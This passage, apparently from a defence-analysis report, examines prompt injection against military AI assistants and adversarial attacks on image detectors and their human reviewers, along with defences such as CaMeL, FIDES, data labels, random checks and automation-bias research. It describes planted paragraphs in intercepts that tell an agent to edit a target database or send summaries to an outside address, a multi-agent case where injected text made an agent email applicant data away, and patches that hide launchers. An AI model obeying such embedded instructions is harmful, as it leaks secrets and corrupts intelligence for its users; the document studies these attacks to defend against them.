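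Getting hostile text in through an intercepted message takes the enemy even less effort. He transmits the message on a frequency he knows the other side monitors, and the other side's own collection system carries it into the closed network.

The enemy cannot see into the network, does not know what the tools are called, and gets no sign that anyone has opened the file. Public tests often make the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knows which tools the assistant has. The enemy can still practise on commercial versions of the same models and put the hostile paragraph in hundreds of files with almost no effort. The closed network removes an easy route for sending secrets to the internet, but an agent that can edit records or message other units could still do damage inside.

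### Separating the planner from the reader

Filters for hostile text make attacks harder, but an attacker who adapts can write text that fools both the filter and the model.

A more dependable approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text and to restrict what can happen next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They offer six patterns for building agents this way.

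| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text in a report could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model, which never reads the report |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a step, such as the wording of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each report and returns only a simple answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that one report |
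| Dual model | A planner has tools but never sees the report; a reader sees the report but has no tools | Falsify what the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Falsify the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a search or command | Influence the answer, because this pattern guards against hostile text in the request |

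Map-reduce suits an officer who has forty patrol reports and wants to know which ones mention a certain bridge. A separate copy of the model reads each report and answers yes or no, so a hostile paragraph in one report can change only the answer for that report. If twelve reports actually mention the bridge, the officer will see a count of eleven, twelve or thirteen. If one model read all forty reports together, the hostile paragraph could also change what the model writes about the other thirty-nine.

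The patterns give up flexibility for this protection. An agent that fixes its plan in advance cannot decide to search for an unfamiliar name it finds in a report, which intelligence analysts do routinely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that limit because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They support the patterns with ten case studies, including an email assistant and a medical chatbot, rather than benchmark scores.

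### Labels that follow the data

Separating the planner from the reader leaves a weakness when the plan depends on something the reader finds. Suppose an officer asks an assistant to send a map to the liaison officer whose address is in a forwarded message. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the map. But the reader takes the address from untrusted text, so a hostile sentence in the message could substitute a different address, and the assistant would send the map to the wrong recipient while still following the plan.

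CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by attaching labels to data. Its planner writes a short program, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs it line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes two labels on each value, one for where it came from and one for who may read it. Before the interpreter runs a tool, a rule written in code checks the labels on all the tool's inputs and allows or denies the call. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, uses similar labels but hides text from the planner only when it is less trusted than what the planner has already seen.

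Labels also have to survive when the software combines data. If a summary draws on reports A and B, it counts as trusted only if both are trusted, and

readers(summary) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

The sign ∩ means the people who are on both lists. If the analyst, the brigade staff and an allied liaison officer may read report A, but only the analyst and the brigade staff may read report B, the summary of both reports must not go to the liaison officer.

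### Summarising one intercepted report

An analyst asks an assistant to summarise intercept 31. One paragraph of the intercept contains instructions for any software reading it to move a depot in the target database and send the day's summaries to a specified address. In an unprotected agent, the model receives the analyst's request and this paragraph in one stream of text, and may request both actions. The surrounding software would carry them out like any other requests.

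In a protected system the planner sees only the analyst's request and writes three lines:

```
report = read_intercept(31)
summary = reader("Summarise this report", report)
show_to_analyst(summary)
```

The interpreter runs the first line, labels the text as untrusted and viewable by the analyst and the brigade staff, and passes it to the reader. The reader may well follow the hostile paragraph, but it has no tools, so it can only change what the summary says. The summary inherits the report's labels. On the third line, the code confirms that the analyst is allowed to see the summary and displays it. No line sends a message or edits the database, and the hostile paragraph cannot add a line that does.

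The rules become necessary when an agent has to do more than display a summary. A force might set them as follows.

| Tool | Rule in code | If the impulse came from intercept 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Display text | The user must be a permitted reader | Allowed |
| Send a message | The decision to send and the address must come from a trusted source, and every recipient must be a permitted reader | Refused |
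| Change a target record | The decision and the new values must come from a trusted source | Refused |
| Delete or move a file | The decision must come from a trusted source | Refused |

The analyst can still have the summary sent to his commander, because the analyst would then be the one who decides to send it and supplies the address. The summary's content remains untrusted, so the commander's copy should show that it comes from an enemy text.

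Someone has to attach the right label. Captured documents are untrusted because an enemy wrote them, but the team that copied the laptop signed the batch, and careless software might treat a valid signature as a sign of trust. The label has to reflect who wrote the words, not who handled the file last. It also has to survive copying. If an analyst pastes part of the summary into a new request, the assistant receives the hostile words as his own instruction, with no trace of where they came from.

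### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software with hostile text planted in the data. Its 97 tasks are all civilian and involve email, files, chat, banking and travel.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. After they removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks had succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES. With the rules switched off, 21 succeeded, about as many as against a simpler defence that disables tools the task does not need. However, the team had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not what happens when someone labels data wrongly.

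Several later works give figures for CaMeL. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reprints CaMeL's published results for two models, and *SecureClaw*, which proposes a competing system, includes a rerun of CaMeL.

| Test on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 0, compared with 152 without protection | 50%, compared with 84% without protection |
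| CaMeL with o4-mini-high, in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) | 1 of 963 | 63% to 81%, depending on the type of task |
| CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro, same source | 0 of 963 | 1% to 54%, depending on the type of task |
| CaMeL rerun, in *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0 of 629 | 30% |

Both systems stopped almost every attack, but the loss of usefulness varied widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL achieves "comparable task performance", which is hard to reconcile with the lower figures in the table. The choice of model explains part of the variation. CaMeL's planner has to write a program for handling data it has not seen, and some models do this much better than others. FIDES also depended on the model, and its success on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

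Some of the lost tasks are ones the rules should block. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker wants it to do. Staff officers also receive documents that they are meant to follow, such as orders from their own headquarters. An agent could act on such an order only if the order was labelled as trusted, so a forged order with a stolen signature would be especially dangerous.

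FIDES can recover some flexibility by giving the planner a limited answer from the text. For example, the reader might return only whether an intercept mentions a certain bridge, and the planner could then choose its next step. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice from twelve vehicle types carries about 3.6 bits. Neither is enough to hold an instruction. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, which can send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan.

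AgentDojo may also make the defences look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) compares five of them on AgentDojo and on a new set of less predictable tasks. With every defence that ran on GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer of the new tasks than an unprotected agent did. Intelligence work probably resembles the new tasks more closely, because each document affects what an analyst looks for next.

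### When one agent instructs another

A force with many thousands of agents will want them to pass work to one another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this can undo CaMeL's protection even if every agent runs it. Ilia Shumailov, one of the team, also worked on CaMeL.

Their example used three agents running on GPT-5.2. A coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, had it summarised, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The team had planted hostile text in the database. The planners in the first two agents did not see it, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treated the whole instruction as a request from its user. Its planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

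The remedy is to give each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the receiving planner can pass the data along without reading it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on five models, with 949 attacks on each, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. They set no rules for individual tools, so the test covered only the separation of instructions from data.

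On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the two inputs. The unprotected models differed widely, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's score, since larger tests with attackers who adapt have found some successful attacks against every leading model tested.

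Stronger models also lost less usefulness. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the second input lowered the share for those two by less than one further point. This suggests that data-flow control will reduce usefulness less as models improve, though 13 points is still a large loss for a busy headquarters.

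### A false summary breaks no rule

In the intercept 31 example, the reader cannot access the database, but it writes the summary. Suppose the intercept reports that three battalions have moved south, and the hostile paragraph contains an instruction to leave out the third. The analyst receives a fluent summary that mentions only two, even though the planner followed its plan, the labels were correct, and the code properly allowed the analyst to see the text.

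Costa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, giving the example of an email that causes the reader to produce an empty summary. A stricter rule could require everything a tool receives to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant could not forward a summary of any enemy document. The gap also affects how to read the test results. When they reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, they discounted some partly because the attack had only altered text, without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but for an intelligence assistant the altered text may be the most harmful outcome.

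An enemy can put false information in a report without prompt injection, as armies have long done. That deceives even someone who reads the original, but the same reader can see whatever an injected prompt made the assistant leave out of its summary. The assistant could therefore show the original passage beside each claim. This would expose an invented battalion better than an omitted one, because a battalion left out of the summary has no passage beside it.

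### Asking a person to approve each action

When the rules cannot settle a case, the agent can ask its user. In Willison's account of CaMeL, the system automatically sends messages to known and trusted addresses and can request approval for others. A careful user reviewing individual actions could stop a message to the wrong recipient or an unexpected change to a record.

The usual objection to relying on human approval is fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can try to talk users into approving. Willison points out that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email in 2025 while jet-lagged. These warnings are sensible, but none of the three sources includes measurements of how often people approve harmless or hostile requests, so they do not show how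 much protection a force would get from its own staff.

If 40 analysts each use an agent that takes 50 actions a day, someone has to approve 2,000 actions a day. At 15 seconds each, this takes more than eight hours of staff time. If data-flow rules written in code settle 95% of them, the remaining 100 take 25 minutes. Such rules can therefore make human approval more practical by reserving it for unusual cases. However, people have to write and maintain the rules, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's limitations.

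Some requests are hard to judge however carefully an officer reads them. A computer command may mean nothing to an infantry officer, and an attacker can choose one that looks harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe attacks that hide stolen data in a message as invisible characters, which even a vigilant reviewer would miss. Software could remove such characters before the request appears and use the labels to show where each part of the request came from. An officer would have better reason to refuse if the request read "Send to an address found in a captured document?" instead of "Send to this address?"

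## What a human reviewer can and cannot detect

An officer who refuses an assistant's request has at least seen the request. The case for human review of imagery likewise depends on the reviewer seeing the image that the detector got wrong and not making the same mistake.

### Danks's argument and his own limits

David Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that attacks on military AI need not cause dangerous surprises, because such attacks rarely fool people. In one attack, small changes made a classifier label a turtle as a rifle. In another, a few pieces of tape made an autonomous vehicle swerve into the wrong lane or drive through a stop sign. A person still sees a turtle, and regards tape on a sign as an annoyance. Danks therefore recommends keeping people in or on the loop, where they can "(hopefully!)" recognise an attack and guide the system back to sensible behaviour.

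The recommendation works only if people see the altered image and judge it correctly. Danks is confident that they would judge it correctly but doubts that they would see it in surveillance, where there is too much data for people to process. Some sensors also do part of the analysis themselves and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it, or there may be no time to look. In his extreme case, nuclear weapons, people may keep the decision to use them but will base it on a view of the world that software helped to assemble.

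Later reports support his worry about volume. Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* reported that the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, expected the amount of data from space to rise "precipitously" over the next eight years. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the agency was circulating AI-generated intelligence with a notice that it had "not been touched by human hands". The agency was open about how the intelligence was made, but the notice also means that nobody had reviewed it before it went out.

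### How far attacks on models work on people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether pictures altered to fool models also fool people. They showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. Participants then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The altered pictures had fooled all ten of the team's models, and the alterations, at 32 of the 255 brightness steps, were strong enough to notice. As a control, the team turned each alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but meant it rarely fooled models.

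The attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two models outside the set. It also affected people, but much less. In the cat-and-dog test, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on altered pictures than on the controls.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls. This is probably the same experiment as in the earlier paper, since the numbers of participants match in every category and all seven earlier researchers also worked on the later paper.

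Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the attack did not fool people who had unlimited time. Their evidence was thin, mainly their own judgment of the pictures and an email survey of 13 participants about a picture of a spider. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for about 50 people, the participants still misjudged 13.5% of the altered pictures of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The team accepts that such strong alterations may simply have covered useful details.

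In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, the alterations were much fainter, at 2 to 16 steps. Participants compared two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and answered questions such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. In one of these experiments, people's answers matched the faintest alteration 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers of a model that was not used to create the alterations matched it 85.3% of the time. When people only had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

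These results support Danks's premise for faint edits to clear pictures, though none of the experiments used aerial images. The premise may not hold for ambiguous pictures. Elsayed and colleagues describe a picture of a cat that already looked a little like a dog, in which the alteration remained persuasive even after a long look. A half-covered vehicle seen from 3,000 metres is also ambiguous, and a detector that passes doubtful cases to people will send them many such pictures.

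The premise is weaker when the attacker uses an adversarially trained model to design the alteration. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared alterations designed with ordinary and adversarially trained models. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. The alterations had a Euclidean norm of up to 30. Spread evenly, the largest would shift each colour value by about 8% of its range.

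| Experiment | Viewing time | Effect on people | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, strong alteration | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with controls | Attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on unseen models |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, strong alteration | Unlimited | 13.5% errors | 8.9% errors with controls |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, faintest alteration | Unlimited | 52% chose the favoured answer | 85.3% for an unseen model; 50% by chance |
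| Gaziv and colleagues, designed with an ordinary model | 200 milliseconds | Very little | The same alterations strongly affected similar ordinary models |
| Gaziv and colleagues, designed with a hardened model | 200 milliseconds | About 90% of answers changed | People needed about twice as strong a change as similar hardened models |

When Gaziv and colleagues altered images to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, but the team did not test the several seconds or minutes an analyst might have.

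Hardening a detector is still worthwhile, but the attacks that get past it may be the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports informally that attacks that beat one robust model often also changed what people saw. Suppose a hardened detector misses 10% of attacks and a reviewer would miss 10% of all attacks. Only 1% of attacks would get past both if the two failed independently, but 5% would if the reviewer missed half of the attacks that beat the detector.

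### Predicting the model's mistakes

Danks thinks the conditions that make these attacks work are unintuitive for people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often guess what a model would mistake a picture for. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people and no time limit. Participants knew that a machine had given surprising answers, and had to work out its answer for each picture.

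Participants choosing between two labels for strange-looking patterns picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the test most relevant to adversarial patches, which used photographs with a small noisy area in one corner, people were right about 73% of the time.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement was weaker than it seemed. When Zhou and Firestone's participants had 48 labels to choose from, they matched the machine only about 10% of the time, compared with 2% expected by chance. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like a chainlink fence.

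Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with four possible labels for each picture. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the picture, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, which doesn't help when several labels fit the same colour and shape.

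This skill would be useful to an analyst once an error is known. He might understand why a detector called a striped tarpaulin a bus, and watch for similar tarpaulins. But it would not help him choose which of thousands of pictures to look at.

### Noticing that someone has altered a picture

A reviewer can correct an error without knowing that an attack caused it. For example, he can recognise a launcher even if he overlooks the faint noise around it. But if he treats the error as an ordinary mistake, nobody will look for an attacker or warn other units.

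How often people notice an alteration depends heavily on how the attacker made it. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered pictures with the originals. They identified 94.5% of the pictures altered with an older type of patch, but only 4.2% of those altered with a patch designed to be inconspicuous. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looking for tampering recognised 42% of pictures altered by up to 16 brightness steps and 27.4% of those altered by up to 8. Both papers propose new attacks and use these small viewer studies as evidence that the attacks are hard to notice.

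The best test with professionals comes from medicine. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used software to add signs of cancer to healthy breast scans and remove them from scans of patients with cancer. The changes fooled a diagnostic model on 69.1% of the scans it had originally classified correctly, including 42 of the 44 with signs of cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with signs added. Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to tell real scans from altered ones, and identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

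This attack is more dangerous than noise because it changes the features an expert relies on. A reviewer who believes such a picture will probably make the same mistake as the model. The military equivalent would be an intruder who edits a launcher out of a drone picture and fills the gap with grass. Authenticating the link protects against this much better than relying on an analyst's eyesight.

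Training people to spot fakes may make them worse at recognising real images. The specialists studied 100 real scans beside their altered versions, with the differences displayed. Afterwards, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real scans, and the other three showed no significant change. A force that teaches analysts to look for tampering should also count how many genuine pictures they start to reject.

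### False alarms and hiding attacks

If an enemy makes a detector report a launcher that is not there, a reviewer can open the picture and see that the "launcher" is a printed sheet in a field. A good plywood decoy might fool the reviewer too, but the report at least gives him a chance to examine it.

When an attack hides an object from a detector, the detector reports nothing for a reviewer to check. A launcher may be visible in the picture, but the picture stays among thousands that nobody opens. Forces use detectors to decide where people look, so the better a detector is at directing attention, the less likely anyone is to notice what it has missed. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, credits its Maven programme with "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity".

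A wrong label can also hide a target from the analyst. If an adversarial patch makes the detector label a launcher as a bus, and the analyst's screen shows only military vehicles, the analyst will never see the detection.

Suppose a force collects 10,000 images, and 100 of them show one launcher each. The detector normally flags 90 of those 100 and also raises 99 false alarms. The enemy then uses patches that cut the number of launchers detected to 30, without changing the number of false alarms. An analyst who never makes a mistake reviews every flagged image.

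| | Normal day | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 189 | 129 |
| False alarms the analyst removes | 99 | 99 |
| Launchers the analyst confirms | 90 | 30 |
| Launchers still missed | 10 | 70 |

The analyst finds none of the 70 missed launchers, because none is in a flagged image. His final list is completely accurate, so a commander who checked only that list would think the system was working well.

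The fall from 90 confirmed launchers to 30 might make a reviewer suspicious, but the enemy could simply have moved most of his launchers away. If only 33 remained, the detector would flag about 30 of them at its usual rate and raise about the same number of false alarms. A reviewer who sees only the flagged images cannot tell a withdrawal from an adversarial attack.

### Random checks of unflagged images

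To tell the difference, someone has to look at images the detector did not flag. Under attack there are 9,871 of these, including the 70 missed launchers. A random check of 5% covers about 494 images and finds 3.5 launchers on average. If s is the share of images checked and m is the number of missed launchers, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − s)^m = 1 − 0.95^70 ≈ 97%

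The check is therefore very likely to reveal that the detector is missing launchers, although it leaves about 66 of them undiscovered. Finding one launcher does not prove an attack, because the detector also misses 10 on a normal day, and the same check would find at least one of those about 40% of the time. The number of missed launchers found is better evidence of an attack than the fact that any were found.

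| Launchers found in the 5% check | Chance on a normal day | Chance under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 40% | 97% |
| At least 2 | 9% | 87% |
| At least 3 | 1% | 69% |

If a force ordered a wider search whenever a check found at least two launchers, it would search unnecessarily on about one normal day in eleven and fail to react to about one attack in eight. Raising the threshold to three would nearly eliminate unnecessary searches, but the force would miss almost a third of attacks.

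If each image takes 30 seconds, reviewing the 129 flagged images takes just over an hour, and the random check adds about four hours. Searching the remaining unflagged images after an alarm would take 78 hours of work, or nearly four hours for 20 analysts. The launchers may have moved by then, but the force would at least know not to assume that unflagged images contain no launchers.

These figures assume that the analyst recognises every launcher he sees. If he recognises only 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 97% to 92%. A force can measure the share he recognises by secretly adding pictures of known launchers to the sample.

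Random checks are much weaker against an enemy who hides only a few valuable targets. If the AI misses five hidden launchers and nothing else, checking a random 5% of the unflagged images has only a 23% chance of finding at least one. Reaching 90% would require checking about 37%. The force can improve its chances by checking more images of likely hiding places, such as barns near main roads, but it should keep part of the sample random in case the enemy has guessed which places those are.

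### What reviewers need

A reviewer needs the original picture, including the area around the object. The detector's label and score do not reveal mistakes, and a tight crop might cut out the ground where a lack of wheel tracks would show that a vehicle is a decoy. Random checks are impossible if the sensor discards its images, so a drone that would otherwise send home only its detections should also send a random sample of everything it recorded. The detector must not influence which images are selected, or the sample will leave out the same things the detector missed.

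Some deceptions, such as camouflage and good decoys, also work on people. To detect them, a reviewer needs to compare the picture with a source that the same deception is unlikely to have affected. Zhou and colleagues point out that a radiologist can compare a suspicious scan with the patient's earlier scans and medical history. An analyst might similarly use last week's picture of the field, a radar pass or a report from nearby troops. A second detector that examines the same picture is a poor substitute, since the same adversarial patch may fool both detectors.

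Reviewers need time mainly because they have to compare sources. In five seconds an analyst can confirm that an object looks like a launcher, but cannot find out whether it has moved in the past few days. Some evidence suggests that speed itself also makes people easier to mislead. Elsayed and colleagues ran a version of their test in which both available answers were wrong, and the attack significantly influenced people's fastest answers but not their slowest. This does not prove that slowing down would have helped, because people may have answered faster when an alteration was more convincing.

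Reviewers also need to know how their model fails. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help them choose which images to check. If records show that the detector missed 40% of vehicles in snow, they know to check more snowy images. They should also know about less obvious attacks. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier work in which a patch in the background suppressed detection of the target. An analyst who looked for strange patterns only on vehicles would miss such a patch.

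Practice may help people recognise attacks, but the evidence is uncertain. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants matched eight pictures resembling television static to the machine's labels, and improved as they went along. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen, so people may have improved partly by ruling out the ones they had already matched. A better test for military reviewers would measure whether training helps them find more hidden vehicles in new pictures without raising more false alarms.

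### Explanations written by software

LASR warns that the explanations software gives users for its conclusions are often themselves AI-generated, and can obscure the real reason for a decision or hide flaws in it. Reviewers have too little time to examine everything, which makes it tempting to rely on these explanations, but LASR wants users to learn to question them.

Suppose a detector labels a plywood decoy as a launcher, and a language model has to explain the result from the label and score, without the picture. It might write that the object has a raised tube, eight wheels and a support vehicle nearby. The explanation sounds convincing because these features are typical of launchers, but nothing in the language model's input shows whether any of them is present or what caused the detector to produce that label.

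Giving the language model the picture helps only partly, because the model may describe the plywood tube accurately and still call the object a launcher. An attacker can also target the model that writes the explanation. The altered pictures that people found hard to recognise in the 2026 viewer study were designed to mislead this kind of model, which takes in both images and text. Agreement between the detector and the explanation is therefore weak evidence, because both may depend on the same misleading picture.

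Visual explanations have a similar problem. Some software highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's answer, which should draw attention to a patch. In one example in *IAP*, the software did not highlight the patch that changed the answer, so a reviewer would have looked elsewhere.

Danks considers requiring models to give explanations detailed enough for a person to recognise an attack. He objects that this would limit the choice of models and arguably reduce their performance. It would also do little about attacks that hide objects, because software normally explains only what it reports, not the thousands of images in which it found nothing. LASR likewise says that oversight alone can't catch attacks that reviewers can't see.

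A written explanation can still be useful as a list of claims to check. If it mentions fresh wheel tracks, the reviewer can look for them in the original picture, and should distrust the report if there are none. An experiment on the picture is better evidence than the model's account. If an analyst suspects that a pattern on a roof is hiding a vehicle, he can cover the pattern digitally and run the detector again. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.8, that would strongly suggest that the pattern was suppressing the detection. However, he can only run this test on a picture he has opened.

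## Relying on AI advice too much or too little

An analyst who opens the right picture can still reach the wrong answer because of the software's advice, either by confirming a label that the picture contradicts or by rejecting a correct one.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the software. An analyst does this if he confirms a detector's report that an ambulance is a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. An analyst does this if he glances at a picture of a launcher standing in the open and moves on because the detector reported nothing. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, as when an analyst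 dismisses a correct report of a launcher because the same detector was wrong about a barn the day before.

An enemy can use decoys to encourage errors of commission and hide targets from the AI to encourage errors of omission. After a week of easily produced false alarms, analysts may also start to ignore real ones.

### Patriot and Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot batteries and the US Navy's Aegis ships track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Both can run with a human in the loop, who approves each shot, or on the loop. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them because the two services trained their crews to use these similar functions in very different ways.

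The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic firing the default, since a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision, and critics complained that its training consisted of rote drills. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recounts how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, killing its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. These were two of only 11 Patriot launches, according to Breaking Defense. In some of the war's Patriot incidents, a person had confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft, which is an error of commission by a human in the loop.

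The crews had very few real targets to find. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official review that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If the software had wrongly marked 1 sortie in 1,000 as a threat, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five.

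The Army tried to correct this during the war, and had already brought in measures to put people firmly in control when Patriot shot down the F-18. In a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS, John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, blamed a mix of human and machine failures. He warned that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its setting.

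The Navy favoured human judgement and had several sailors take part in identifying each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

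Accounts differ on why the crew shot down the airliner. A Georgetown brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attributes it to bias against the automation, although it also says that the crew "did not seem to recognize" the correct reading. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that the crew rejected that reading, which makes the case an example of algorithm aversion. An article from the Stanley Center says the opposite, that Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted it too much. The Georgetown brief is more convincing because it identifies the readings that the crew got wrong. But if the crew never took in those readings, distrust was not the cause, and a clearer display might have helped more than greater trust in the system.

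The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that decisions by procurement officials and contractors, as well as by operators, contributed to both disasters. In Patriot's case, he points to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the companies that wrote it.

### The nine-country experiment

Accidents cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because nobody records the cases in which they resisted it. Horowitz and Kahn measured this in 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; published in a journal in 2024).

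Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten scored rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and participants had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. After answering, they usually saw advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

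People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate rose with people's background in AI up to a point, then fell.

| Background in AI | Chance of changing the answer at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as following news about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
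| Experience, such as programming or using AI products | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Complete beginners are wary of AI, people with a little background rely on it too much, and experts fall in between. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

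The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer is the right thing to do when the advice is correct and the first answer was wrong. The average participant scored 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most people had little reason to prefer their own judgment. There is also little data at the upper end of the scale, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence that background helps. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

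### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the wings and tail to check the answer against a guide.

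| What the participant did | AI advice was wrong | AI advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer to match the advice | Automation bias: 3.9% of cadets' trials, 9.0% of civilians' | Correct use |
| Did not change the answer to match | Correct rejection | Algorithm aversion: 44.4% of cadets' trials, 45.1% of civilians' |

By these figures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, but rejected correct advice about as often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need separate remedies.

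The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of all easy trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 of 516 trials, and the civilians' 9.0% is 143 of 1,592. But people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it, which happened in about half the trials. The rate at which wrong advice misleads people should therefore be calculated from those trials alone.

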